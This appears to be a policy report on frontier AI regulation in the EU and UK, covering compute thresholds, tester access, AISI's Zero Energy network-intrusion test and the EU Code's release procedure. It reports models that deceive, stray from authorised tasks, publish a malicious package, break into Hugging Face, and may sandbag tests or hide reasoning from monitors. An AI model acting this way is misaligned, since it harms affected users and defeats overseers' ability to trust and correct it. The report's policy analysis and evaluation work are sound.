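The compute threshold does not count the computation that a model uses once customers have it. A model can often solve harder problems by working through a longer chain of reasoning, or by making many attempts and picking the best. Ansari finds that the EU threshold, the revoked American reporting rule and the emerging British approach all omit this computation.

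A model could perform far better than its training computation suggests. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ after its users increase the computation per task ten-thousandfold. The model would be well below the EU's threshold but perform like one far above it. The paper cautions that extra computation brings diminishing returns unless researchers have prepared the model to use it, so an old model would probably waste most of a huge computing budget. It suggests a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. The EU rules already partly address this, because the computation used for that additional training counts towards the total. The computation used to generate practice answers during training arguably counts too.

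Developers can also reduce the compute used in training itself. In model expansion, a developer builds a large model from a smaller one it has already trained. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the reduction at between 20 and 76 per cent and argues for a lower EU threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ when a developer uses this technique. In distillation, a small model learns from a large one. Under the guidelines, the small model's total excludes the compute used to train the large model but includes the compute the large model uses to generate unpublished training text for the small one.

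In principle the Act can deal with all this because it tests for capability, so a model that matches the most advanced ones belongs in the upper tier whatever its compute. But a provider whose model is below the threshold has no duty to notify, so the Commission would have to discover the model and then show that it qualified. The Act lets the Commission adopt further benchmarks and indicators for this purpose. In February 2026, however, an internal note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission had de-prioritised, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

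The opposite complaint is that the threshold catches too many models. When lawmakers settled on 10²⁵ in 2023, very few models exceeded it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 publicly available models had done so by April 2025, and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A threshold of 10²⁶ would roughly halve the central forecast, from 165 to 81. These counts are worldwide, and not all of the models will be on the EU market, but a growing share of the upper tier will be some way behind the frontier.

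Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can make the change without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but that in April it had still not committed to an update. Ansari listed the 10²⁵ threshold as still in force in September, after the July amendments, and the Commission does not appear to have revised its guidelines.

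A higher threshold would spare companies whose models no longer count as advanced, but it would also widen the gap in coverage below the threshold, where efficient models with large computing budgets fall. It makes most sense alongside a working capability test, which the Commission has put off. Until then, providers of mediocre models above the threshold can use the rebuttal procedure, which requires some paperwork.

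### The UK's sector route

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill bases a company's duties on its role in supplying essential services (electricity, water, healthcare, transport or digital infrastructure), regardless of the size of its model. Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence would instead have based coverage on a system's capability.

Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the bill would extend regulation to data centres and to companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity demand. An AI company with a large data centre in Britain might therefore be regulated, but its duties would concern the data centre's security and would not include testing the models running there.

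A model developer is most likely to be covered by the bill as a critical supplier. A regulator would designate a company as one because an essential service depends on it. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight one, both the model and its developer could fall within this category. This is a broad reading, from an opinion piece hostile to the bill. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the bill is targeted and does not aim to regulate every business. The commentary also says that later regulations and guidance should settle the definition of a critical supplier, so the category's scope is still uncertain.

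Much depends on how the developer supplies the model. As introduced in November 2025, the bill required a critical supplier to supply the regulated person directly. A failure in the supplier's systems also had to be capable of disrupting the essential service, with a significant effect on the economy or society. A developer that runs its model on its own servers for a power company could plausibly meet that test, at least if the company relied on the model to balance the grid. If the company only used it to draft letters, an outage would have little effect on the electricity supply.

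Smith's open-weight example is harder to fit. A power company that downloads a model runs its own copy, and the developer may not know about it. A failure in the developer's systems would not interrupt the service, and the developer could not repair the copy remotely. If the model comes inside another firm's software, that firm seems to be the direct supplier.

Ministers have also proposed a power that would affect suppliers without designating them. Amendments from August 2026 would let the government order an essential service provider to add security measures, phase out a vendor's products or stop buying them, according to IT Pro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. The stated targets are vendors that could pose a critical risk to national security, including those with links to hostile states. Such an order could in principle keep a particular AI model out of Britain's power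 stations, but it would bind the customer rather than the developer, who could still sell the model to others.

The broader objection is that these sectors make up only part of the economy. Lord Birt, a crossbench peer, complained that the bill covers just 12 sectors and proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding others as threats emerge. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government rejected the idea of a single regulator. Even with more sectors on the list, regulators could not reach every frontier model through its customers. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no customers, so no regulator could have designated OpenAI as a critical supplier because of it. The bill's separate powers over AI agent incidents address such cases more directly.

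## Getting independent testers access to a model

Once the law covers a model, someone other than its provider has to be able to examine it. Government bodies or independent evaluators have tester access when the provider gives them what they need to do this. Tester access usually goes further than user access, which is customers' permission to use a model, and it often starts before customers can use the model. In the UK, tester access depends on voluntary agreements. In the EU, the European Commission can demand it by law but has hardly used the power.

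### What each kind of access reveals

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt the same labels for levels of access. A black-box tester sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, much as a customer does. A white-box tester can examine the model's weights and internal calculations. Grey-box access is anything in between, a category so broad that a law or contract would do better to list what the provider must supply.

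| What the provider supplies | What the tester can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the product treats customers, including what it refuses to do | Whether the model could do what it refused |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when no filter stops it | How well the filters work |
| Visible reasoning | Why the model took a step, and whether it suspected a test | Any reasoning it did not write down |
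| Fine-tuning | Whether a little more training removes safeguards or brings out hidden abilities | What changed inside the model |
| Weights | How the model represents and processes information | How the provider trained it |
| Internal documents | The training history, the provider's own test results and past incidents | Whatever the provider failed to record |

Testers need access to a model both with and without its safeguards. If the version customers use refuses to write a hacking tool, the tester learns that the safeguards worked on that request, but not whether the model could have written the tool. If a version without safeguards writes it, the model has the ability, but the tester still needs the customer version to find out how easily a criminal could get past the filters.

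Visible reasoning helps to explain ambiguous behaviour. For example, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, and only its written reasoning showed that it doubted whether the attack was real. But models can work out part of an answer without writing the steps down, so a transcript that shows nothing wrong is weak evidence of good intentions.

Fine-tuning access matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. A tester who only queries such a model before its release is examining a version that hostile users will soon modify.

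A model's weights are the most sensitive thing to share with testers, because anyone who copies them has the model. RUSI (2026) has a matrix showing how the risks vary with the level of access, but it advises governments and companies not to let security concerns impede evaluations that are critical to safety. A provider can reduce the risk by letting testers work on its computers, although it can then watch what they do, and testers may not want the company to see which weaknesses they are looking for.

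Testers also need time. An agent can take days to finish one difficult task, and a single run is weak evidence because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Designing a good test takes much longer. AISI spent five months building the network it used for its most important test of 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A tester who started work only when a provider announced a new model would have no test ready.

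### AISI's network test of December 2026

That network, called Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate computer for administrators and automated security software on each machine. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no route planted by its designers for an attacker to find, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

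Each run started on a computer that had network access but no login details for the company's systems. The model had to take control of the Windows machines in the research division by recovering the administrator's password in its scrambled form, known as a hash. AISI gave it this objective and no hints. On 1 December, AISI published the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
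|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

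Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. If the runs were independent, a model with a 78 per cent success rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even that rate would be alarming at this price. Besides repeating known attacks, the models formed and tested hypotheses about the defences and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

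Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Nobody was defending the network. The security software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to its alerts.
- A setup error gave the models a head start. A misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers.
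- Some Windows protections were off because they worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

Because of the setup error, the test provides little evidence of whether these models can break into a company from outside. AISI calls the starting point "assumed compromise", although the models still had no login details. The error cannot fully explain the result, since GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same challenge and failed every time. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. A competent security team would have a long time to notice something during a 15-hour run, and the test did not measure whether the models could stay hidden.

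Other conditions probably limited the models' performance. Unlike in its July tests, AISI gave the agents no internet access, so they could not download tools or look things up. It also said better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might improve the results. AISI therefore treats the results as a minimum estimate of the models' capabilities.

An ordinary OpenAI account could not have produced these results. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, but a run on Zero Energy involves hours of continuous hacking, and a refusal at any stage could end it. Repeated attempts could also lead OpenAI to restrict a tester's account, because it places tighter restrictions on accounts it considers higher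 risk, and a conscientious tester on a public account would look very much like an attacker.

UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that OpenAI requires separate verification before customers can use the model's cybersecurity functions. A verified security firm might therefore have more access than the general public, but it would still need OpenAI's permission. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks when AISI published its report, so testers can still need special access after a model is released.

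The results were useful outside AISI. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called them a significant step up and urged organisations to reassess their resilience. The NCSC told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Haigh also cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

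### How the UK's voluntary access has fared

AISI receives models under voluntary agreements with the main developers, who agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to submit new models for testing before deployment. Within months, according to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee was concerned about Politico reports that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted whichever government won the July 2024 election to name any developers that had refused and publish their reasons. Naming a company would have put pressure on it without requiring a new law.

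By May 2026, access looked much better. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including with Anthropic over Mythos. "Engaged with" may not mean that AISI tested every model, but ministers clearly regarded the arrangement as a success.

Independent testers' access to models ran into difficulty in September, this time because of the US government. The Indian Express describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* attributes the request to President Trump himself. Infosecurity Magazine says the administration had blocked access for testing bodies anywhere outside the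 United States.

Whether this was a request or a ban makes no practical difference to a tester who has not received the model, but it would matter a good deal for a British law on access. A company that had only agreed to a White House request could give testers access if UK law required it, whereas a company under an American legal prohibition would have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

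AISI confirmed part of the story in a letter published that month, which said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. Britain had therefore not been singled out, but its special relationship with the laboratories had not won it an exemption. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to other companies' models. MPs were meanwhile struggling to get a meeting with AISI. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to press for one it had first requested in July.

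On 12 October, after talks with developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the UN General Assembly, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The December results show that AISI obtained OpenAI's newest models, but there is no comparable public evidence that it ever received Mythos 5.1.

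Asked about the access, Narayan did not promise it would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, criticised that day's announcements as a whole, telling ITPro that they contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

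### Proposals for a statutory right of access

The second of ten gaps identified in the November report of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee objects that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get a model before release, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* notes that independent evaluators outside government have no guaranteed access either. The committee wants its safeguards to apply during development as well as after deployment.

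Existing regulators have no power to test AI systems before release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, has called for independent testing, but this would not require making it mandatory.

The government once planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, but SCL reports that the aim was to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers. Such a law would make AISI harder to abolish but would not entitle it to access any models. In October 2025 a peer asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records the reply of the minister, Baroness Lloyd, who restated the government's preference for regulating AI at the point of use.

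Peers then tried to add stronger powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Mondaq reports that Lord Tarassenko sought three amendments linked to statutory powers for AISI, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. His August amendment would have required certain digital service providers that rely on AI to follow AISI's guidance when managing security risks. Such a power is indirect, because it binds the companies using a model and gives AISI no access to the model itself.

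Two other amendments, both in Parliament's running list of 26 August, would have affected developers more directly. Lord Clement-Jones proposed letting AISI set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect the systems and their developers' practices, and order changes. These powers would have applied only if a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential activities. AISI might therefore have needed evidence of danger before it could inspect a model, even though testers often find that evidence through inspection.

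Baroness Kidron's amendment would have avoided that problem by requiring AISI's approval before certain AI products became available in the UK. A provider would have had to show that its product could not cross listed "red lines", such as autonomously conducting sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Any provider seeking approval would therefore have had a strong reason to grant generous access. But it is much easier to show through testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. AISI was surprised by what the Astra models could do on a network that AISI itself had designed, so it would have found it hard to certify honestly that a product could not cross a red line.

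Lord Tarassenko's amendments do not appear to have succeeded. In mid-October the government tabled its own clause, which Smith says would leave ministers largely free to decide when to inspect an AI company, examine its products or order it to run tests, with sanctions for refusal. If Smith is right, the clause would come close to a statutory right of access, at least for companies within the bill's scope. But Smith opposes the clause and may have described the broadest interpretation of it. A month later the Commons committee still listed access as a gap.

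Opinions also differ on who should hold the power. The Tony Blair Institute argues that AISI should remain a non-regulatory body because enforcement would threaten its status as a trusted, independent source of technical advice. Lord Clement-Jones would have given it enforcement powers. The Commons committee's separate regulator could satisfy both concerns, since the regulator could demand the model and AISI could test it. Companies might still be less candid with AISI if they knew its findings went straight to an enforcer.

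A right to "access" or "inspect" a model would achieve little, whoever held it, if a provider could satisfy it with an ordinary customer account. The right would need to cover versions without safeguards and models the provider is using internally before release. The Tony Blair Institute suggests leaving technical details such as model access out of the main legislation so that officials can update them. That seems sensible, provided Parliament puts the basic right in the Act itself. Ministers' main objection is that the UK could lose the access it already has if it forces providers to grant it.

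### The EU's powers under Articles 91 and 92

The AI Act already contains a legal right of access, which the AI Office exercises for the Commission. It has two parts.

Article 91 lets the Commission require a provider to hand over the technical documentation that the Act makes it keep, and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work. Before sending a formal request, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which may settle the matter. A provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

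Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The power has two triggers:

- **Compliance:** the Office wants to check whether a provider is meeting its duties, and the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. This can apply to any general-purpose model.
- **Systemic risk:** the Office wants to investigate risks at EU level from a model in the upper tier. A qualified alert from the scientific panel is the typical prompt, but the Office can act without one.

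The Commission can request access through an application programming interface, which lets other software send queries to a model, or through other suitable technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The source code used to train and run a large model explains little about the model's behaviour, which depends mostly on the weights. The article does not mention weights.

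If the AI Office wanted to repeat the Zero Energy test on an upper-tier model sold in the EU, it could rely on the systemic risk trigger, so it would not need to exhaust its requests for documents first. It would have to consult the Board, give the provider reasons and set a deadline. It would also have to insist on a version without safeguards. The reference to other technical means probably covers such a version, but a provider could argue that the interface its customers use is sufficient.

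The Act's timing is a greater weakness, because most of its duties for models begin when a provider places them on the market. The Commission may therefore have its clearest right to examine a model only after customers have it. AISI often gets access earlier, but has no right to it. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Signatories agree to involve independent evaluators in their assessments of upper-tier models, subject to exceptions. They also agree to give outside evaluators access after release to a model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

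The Commission's first recorded use of its investigatory powers came in August 2026, when it sent a round of letters about missing training data summaries. These required no access to a model. By early December there was no public record of an evaluation under Article 92. Providers therefore have no precedent for which version of a model the AI Office would demand, or how quickly they would have to supply it.

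## Deciding what a provider must show before release

Once testers know what a model can do, someone must decide whether it is safe enough to release. In the EU, the provider makes that decision itself, under a procedure that requires it to explain its reasons to the AI Office. UK law does not require a provider to produce any safety evidence before releasing a frontier model. A committee of MPs wants to change that and to have ministers set the limits.

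### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act sets four upper-tier duties. The duties to evaluate the model and to assess and mitigate its risks matter most for the release decision, while the other two concern incident reporting and security. None of the four sets a maximum acceptable level of risk, so a provider could halve the chance that its model helps someone build a weapon and still not know whether the law allows it to release the model.

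The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into a sequence of steps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered that the code's safety and security chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time. The chapter sets out how to reach and record a decision, but largely leaves the content of the decision to the provider.

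### The Code's procedure

The provider starts by writing a safety and security framework, which explains how it will assess its models and which results would change its plans. In the framework, the provider must define levels of risk, justify treating some of them as acceptable, and describe the safeguards for each level. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, and disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions.

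Under the Code, the provider must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and no later than two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must then review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if something undermines it, such as a serious incident or a near miss.

The next step is to identify the risks. Every signatory must assess four:

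- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model could make it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, make an attack more damaging, or contribute to an accident.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
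- Harmful manipulation: someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks, which could include major accidents, discrimination or damage to democratic processes. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

The provider then tests the model. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as skilfully as the attackers in the scenario would. If criminals would give the model hacking tools and a lot of computing power, a test in an ordinary chat window is not enough. Testers must also guard against a model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, including design and analysis. The provider uses the results and other evidence to estimate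 how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a numerical probability or a label such as "moderate".

Providers use risk tiers to turn the estimate into a decision. For the four compulsory risks, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Without this unreached tier, a provider could keep releasing stronger models after reaching the top of its own scale, with nothing to measure them against.

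The provider applies its criteria to each risk and to the overall risk, and adds a safety margin in case the tests understated the model's abilities, someone later makes the model more capable, or the safeguards fail. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no figure.

If the provider finds the risks acceptable, it may proceed. If it doesn't, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary. It then adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The safeguards might be filters on requests and answers, further training to refuse dangerous requests, or a launch limited to vetted users.

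### The report to the AI Office

The provider sets out its reasoning in a Model Report, which must justify the decision to proceed, describe the safety margin, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report also contains the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the scores itself.

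The Code also requires providers to compare the risks with and without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis on the website of the research group FAR.AI, found that most AI companies reported test results for only one or the other.

The provider must send the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market. It can take up to 15 business days longer if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim report. The interim report gives the reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the detailed test results, so the Office may not receive them until three weeks after customers start using the model.

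Under the Code, a provider does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. Once the provider has completed its own assessment and submitted its report, it can launch the model the same day. The Office can investigate or intervene later.

Independent external evaluators normally have to test the model as well. A provider can skip this if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already completed the procedure. Its benchmark scores must be no higher than that model's, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and know of no feature that would make it materially riskier. A model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the comparison even though it never went through the procedure. This matters little for frontier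 models, because a new one would almost certainly outscore a model from mid-2025.

A provider can also go without external evaluators if it fails to find qualified ones after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then count their absence as an extra source of uncertainty. This exception could matter more, because it also applies to the most capable models, which few people can test.

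### A worked example

Suppose a provider's framework contains these four invented tiers for cyber offence. A real provider would have to write something similar. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has published a template framework based mainly on the Code, with placeholders for the provider to fill in.

| Tier | What the model can do with its safeguards off | What the provider requires before release |
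|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain and repeat known attacks | Training to refuse harmful requests |
| 2 | Take over a small, weakly defended test network in at least half of runs | Filters that block hacking requests |
| 3 | Take over a hardened test network in at least half of runs | Hacking functions only for vetted security firms; stronger filters for everyone else |
| 4 | Take over a hardened network while human defenders respond | No release until the provider has developed new safeguards |

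The provider's current model is in tier 2. The provider tests a new model on the hardened network, and the model takes over in 4 of 10 runs. That 40 per cent success rate is below the threshold for tier 3, but ten runs are too few to measure the rate precisely. A model that really succeeds half the time would still succeed in four or fewer runs in about 38 per cent of such tests. To allow for this, the provider's framework includes a safety margin that treats a tier as reached once the measured success rate passes 30 per cent, so the new model is in tier 3.

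The company had planned to launch with its tier 2 filters, but it now has to judge the risk of doing so unacceptable. It restricts the hacking functions to vetted security firms, strengthens the filters for everyone else and repeats the assessment. This time, its testers also try to make the public version do what the unprotected model did. If they repeatedly succeed, the company needs to improve the filters and repeat the assessment again. If they fail despite a serious effort, it can judge the remaining risk acceptable, write up its reasons and launch.

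A provider launching a model on Monday 7 September 2026 would have to finalise its framework by 24 August. External evaluators who needed 20 business days would have to start by 10 August, and a provider that still had to find them would have to open its public call by 13 July. Even that schedule would leave only a weekend to act on their findings, so a careful provider would start much earlier. The Model Report would be due on 7 September, or on 28 September if the AI Office accepted a delay.

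Suppose a competitor gets identical results, but its framework defines tier 3 as success in 80 per cent of runs, with a safety margin of 10 percentage points. Its model stays in tier 2 and goes on sale with ordinary filters. Both companies have completed every step, but one has released a model that the other would have considered too dangerous to sell in that form.

### The provider as its own judge

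The main weakness of the EU procedure is that the provider sets the threshold, chooses most of the tests and the size of the safety margin, and then judges whether its own model has reached the threshold. A company under pressure to launch can use any of these decisions to get the answer it wants without falsifying anything.

The AI Office could tell the second company that it had justified its 80 per cent threshold poorly, and a sufficiently poor assessment would breach Article 55. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a common threshold, so the Office would have to challenge the company's reasoning, which is harder than showing that it had breached a fixed limit. Evidence to the Commons business committee that providers apply different thresholds suggests that this difficulty is real.

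Providers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic issued a third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes it as a plan that the company can change at any time, not a set of commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he recounts Nathan Calvin's complaint that the new version abandoned the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Under the EU Code, a signatory that changes its framework must record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office, but it does not need the Office's consent.

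Leaving so much to providers is defensible because they know their models best and nobody yet knows which test score corresponds to an unacceptable risk. A threshold fixed in 2025 would probably have been out of date by the end of 2026. But the arrangement depends on companies being willing to act against their commercial interests, and on outsiders being able to tell when they haven't.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

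Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included increased deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. In the Code's terms, these are signs of a loss-of-control risk.

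This is evidence that self-assessment can work. OpenAI had a finished model and a release date, and its competitors were launching their own models, but its staff still applied a standard that the model failed, and they did so without an order from a regulator.

One decision reveals little about the standard, however. Outsiders don't know how close GPT-6.1 Astra came to the threshold, or how narrowly earlier models had passed. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only two months earlier, and another incident caused by a deceptive model would have been very damaging, so the company may have been more cautious than usual. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't easily judge how much the underlying problem had diminished.

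David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, left in 2026 and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him arguing that the companies' culture is a deeper problem than particular rules or laws. Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI presented its evidence, although he was also explaining his own decision to leave. If he is right, requiring providers to write detailed reports would not be enough, because the people writing such reports at OpenAI already had doubts.

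### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports covering its models as a group and has let METR see material it withholds from the public. In its August 2026 report, the company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) was low as of July. METR published its assessment on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

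METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and had much less confidence in the company's alignment training and safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples missing from the public version suggested to METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

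The agreement on the conclusion is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reason will no longer apply as they improve, and the provider will then need the evidence about alignment and safeguards that METR found lacking. The Code's requirement to name the conditions under which a justification would fail is useful here, since a much more capable next model would be an obvious one to include.

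In May, METR had reached an even less favourable view of a different section, in which Anthropic argued in February that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but the two reviews together suggest that Anthropic has been more confident than its published evidence justifies.

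The reviews also show the value of an independent reader, because METR could compare the private evidence with the public version and the public could not. But Anthropic chose to invite the review, and METR published it months after the period it covered. Neither the favourable conclusion nor the criticism affected whether the models went on sale. According to Mowshowitz's account of its policy, Anthropic has said only that it will work towards a practice of seeking comprehensive external review.

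### The UK proposals

The Commons business committee identified ten gaps, three of which concern the evidence for a release: there are no agreed harm thresholds, no independent verification, and no requirement to provide safety evidence beforehand. Together, its recommendations would take much of the judgement away from the provider. SCL reports that developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

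| | EU Code of Practice | Commons committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | The provider | Ministers, with technical evidence from AISI |
| Who checks the provider's claims | External evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office | Independent evaluators, whose involvement a regulator could require |
| When the evidence is due | By release, or up to 15 business days later for the full report | Before deployment |

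The proposed regulator's power to prohibit a deployment would not necessarily amount to requiring a licence for every release, because the regulator might seldom use it.

The case for letting ministers decide is mainly about legitimacy. When a company releases a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, most of the people at risk have no say in the decision and get none of the profits. The committee argues that firms, Parliament and the public are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. An article in Tech Policy Press makes a similar case by comparing AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers are not the sole judges of their products' safety and independent institutions decide how much risk is tolerable.

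Setting such a limit is harder than assigning the job, because politicians can most easily express it as an amount of harm, and no test of a model measures how many deaths it would cause. Anthropic's draft bill for the US Congress, for example, would let the government block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

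Suppose ministers ruled out any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack on that scale. A tester would have to estimate how many people might attempt one, how many of them would get past an obstacle only with the model's help, and how often those people would then succeed. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27. Companies define their tiers by capability partly to avoid this calculation. A workable British system would probably need both kinds of limit. Ministers would decide what harm is intolerable, and AISI would translate that into test results that would stop a release. Ministers could then keep the same limit for years while AISI updated the tests.

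The Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed an AI bill that is less specific to frontier models. It would sort systems and models by level of risk and put heavier duties on the riskier ones, according to the committee's September announcement.

Ministers have been more cautious. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that the government might eventually make testing before release a legal requirement. The report relied on evidence Narayan gave on 8 July, before the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in. The transcript, published in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), shows that he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing at some point. He spent most of his answer defending the voluntary system, so describing a legal requirement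 as "under consideration" somewhat overstates his position.

By October Burnham was using stronger language, telling AI companies in a speech reported by Tech.eu: "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He also promised to legislate wherever necessary. The EU Code has a similar rule, but in Britain this was only advice. AISI is expected to publish proposed technical standards for the international agreement Burnham wants, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If those standards include common tests, they could make thresholds comparable between companies.

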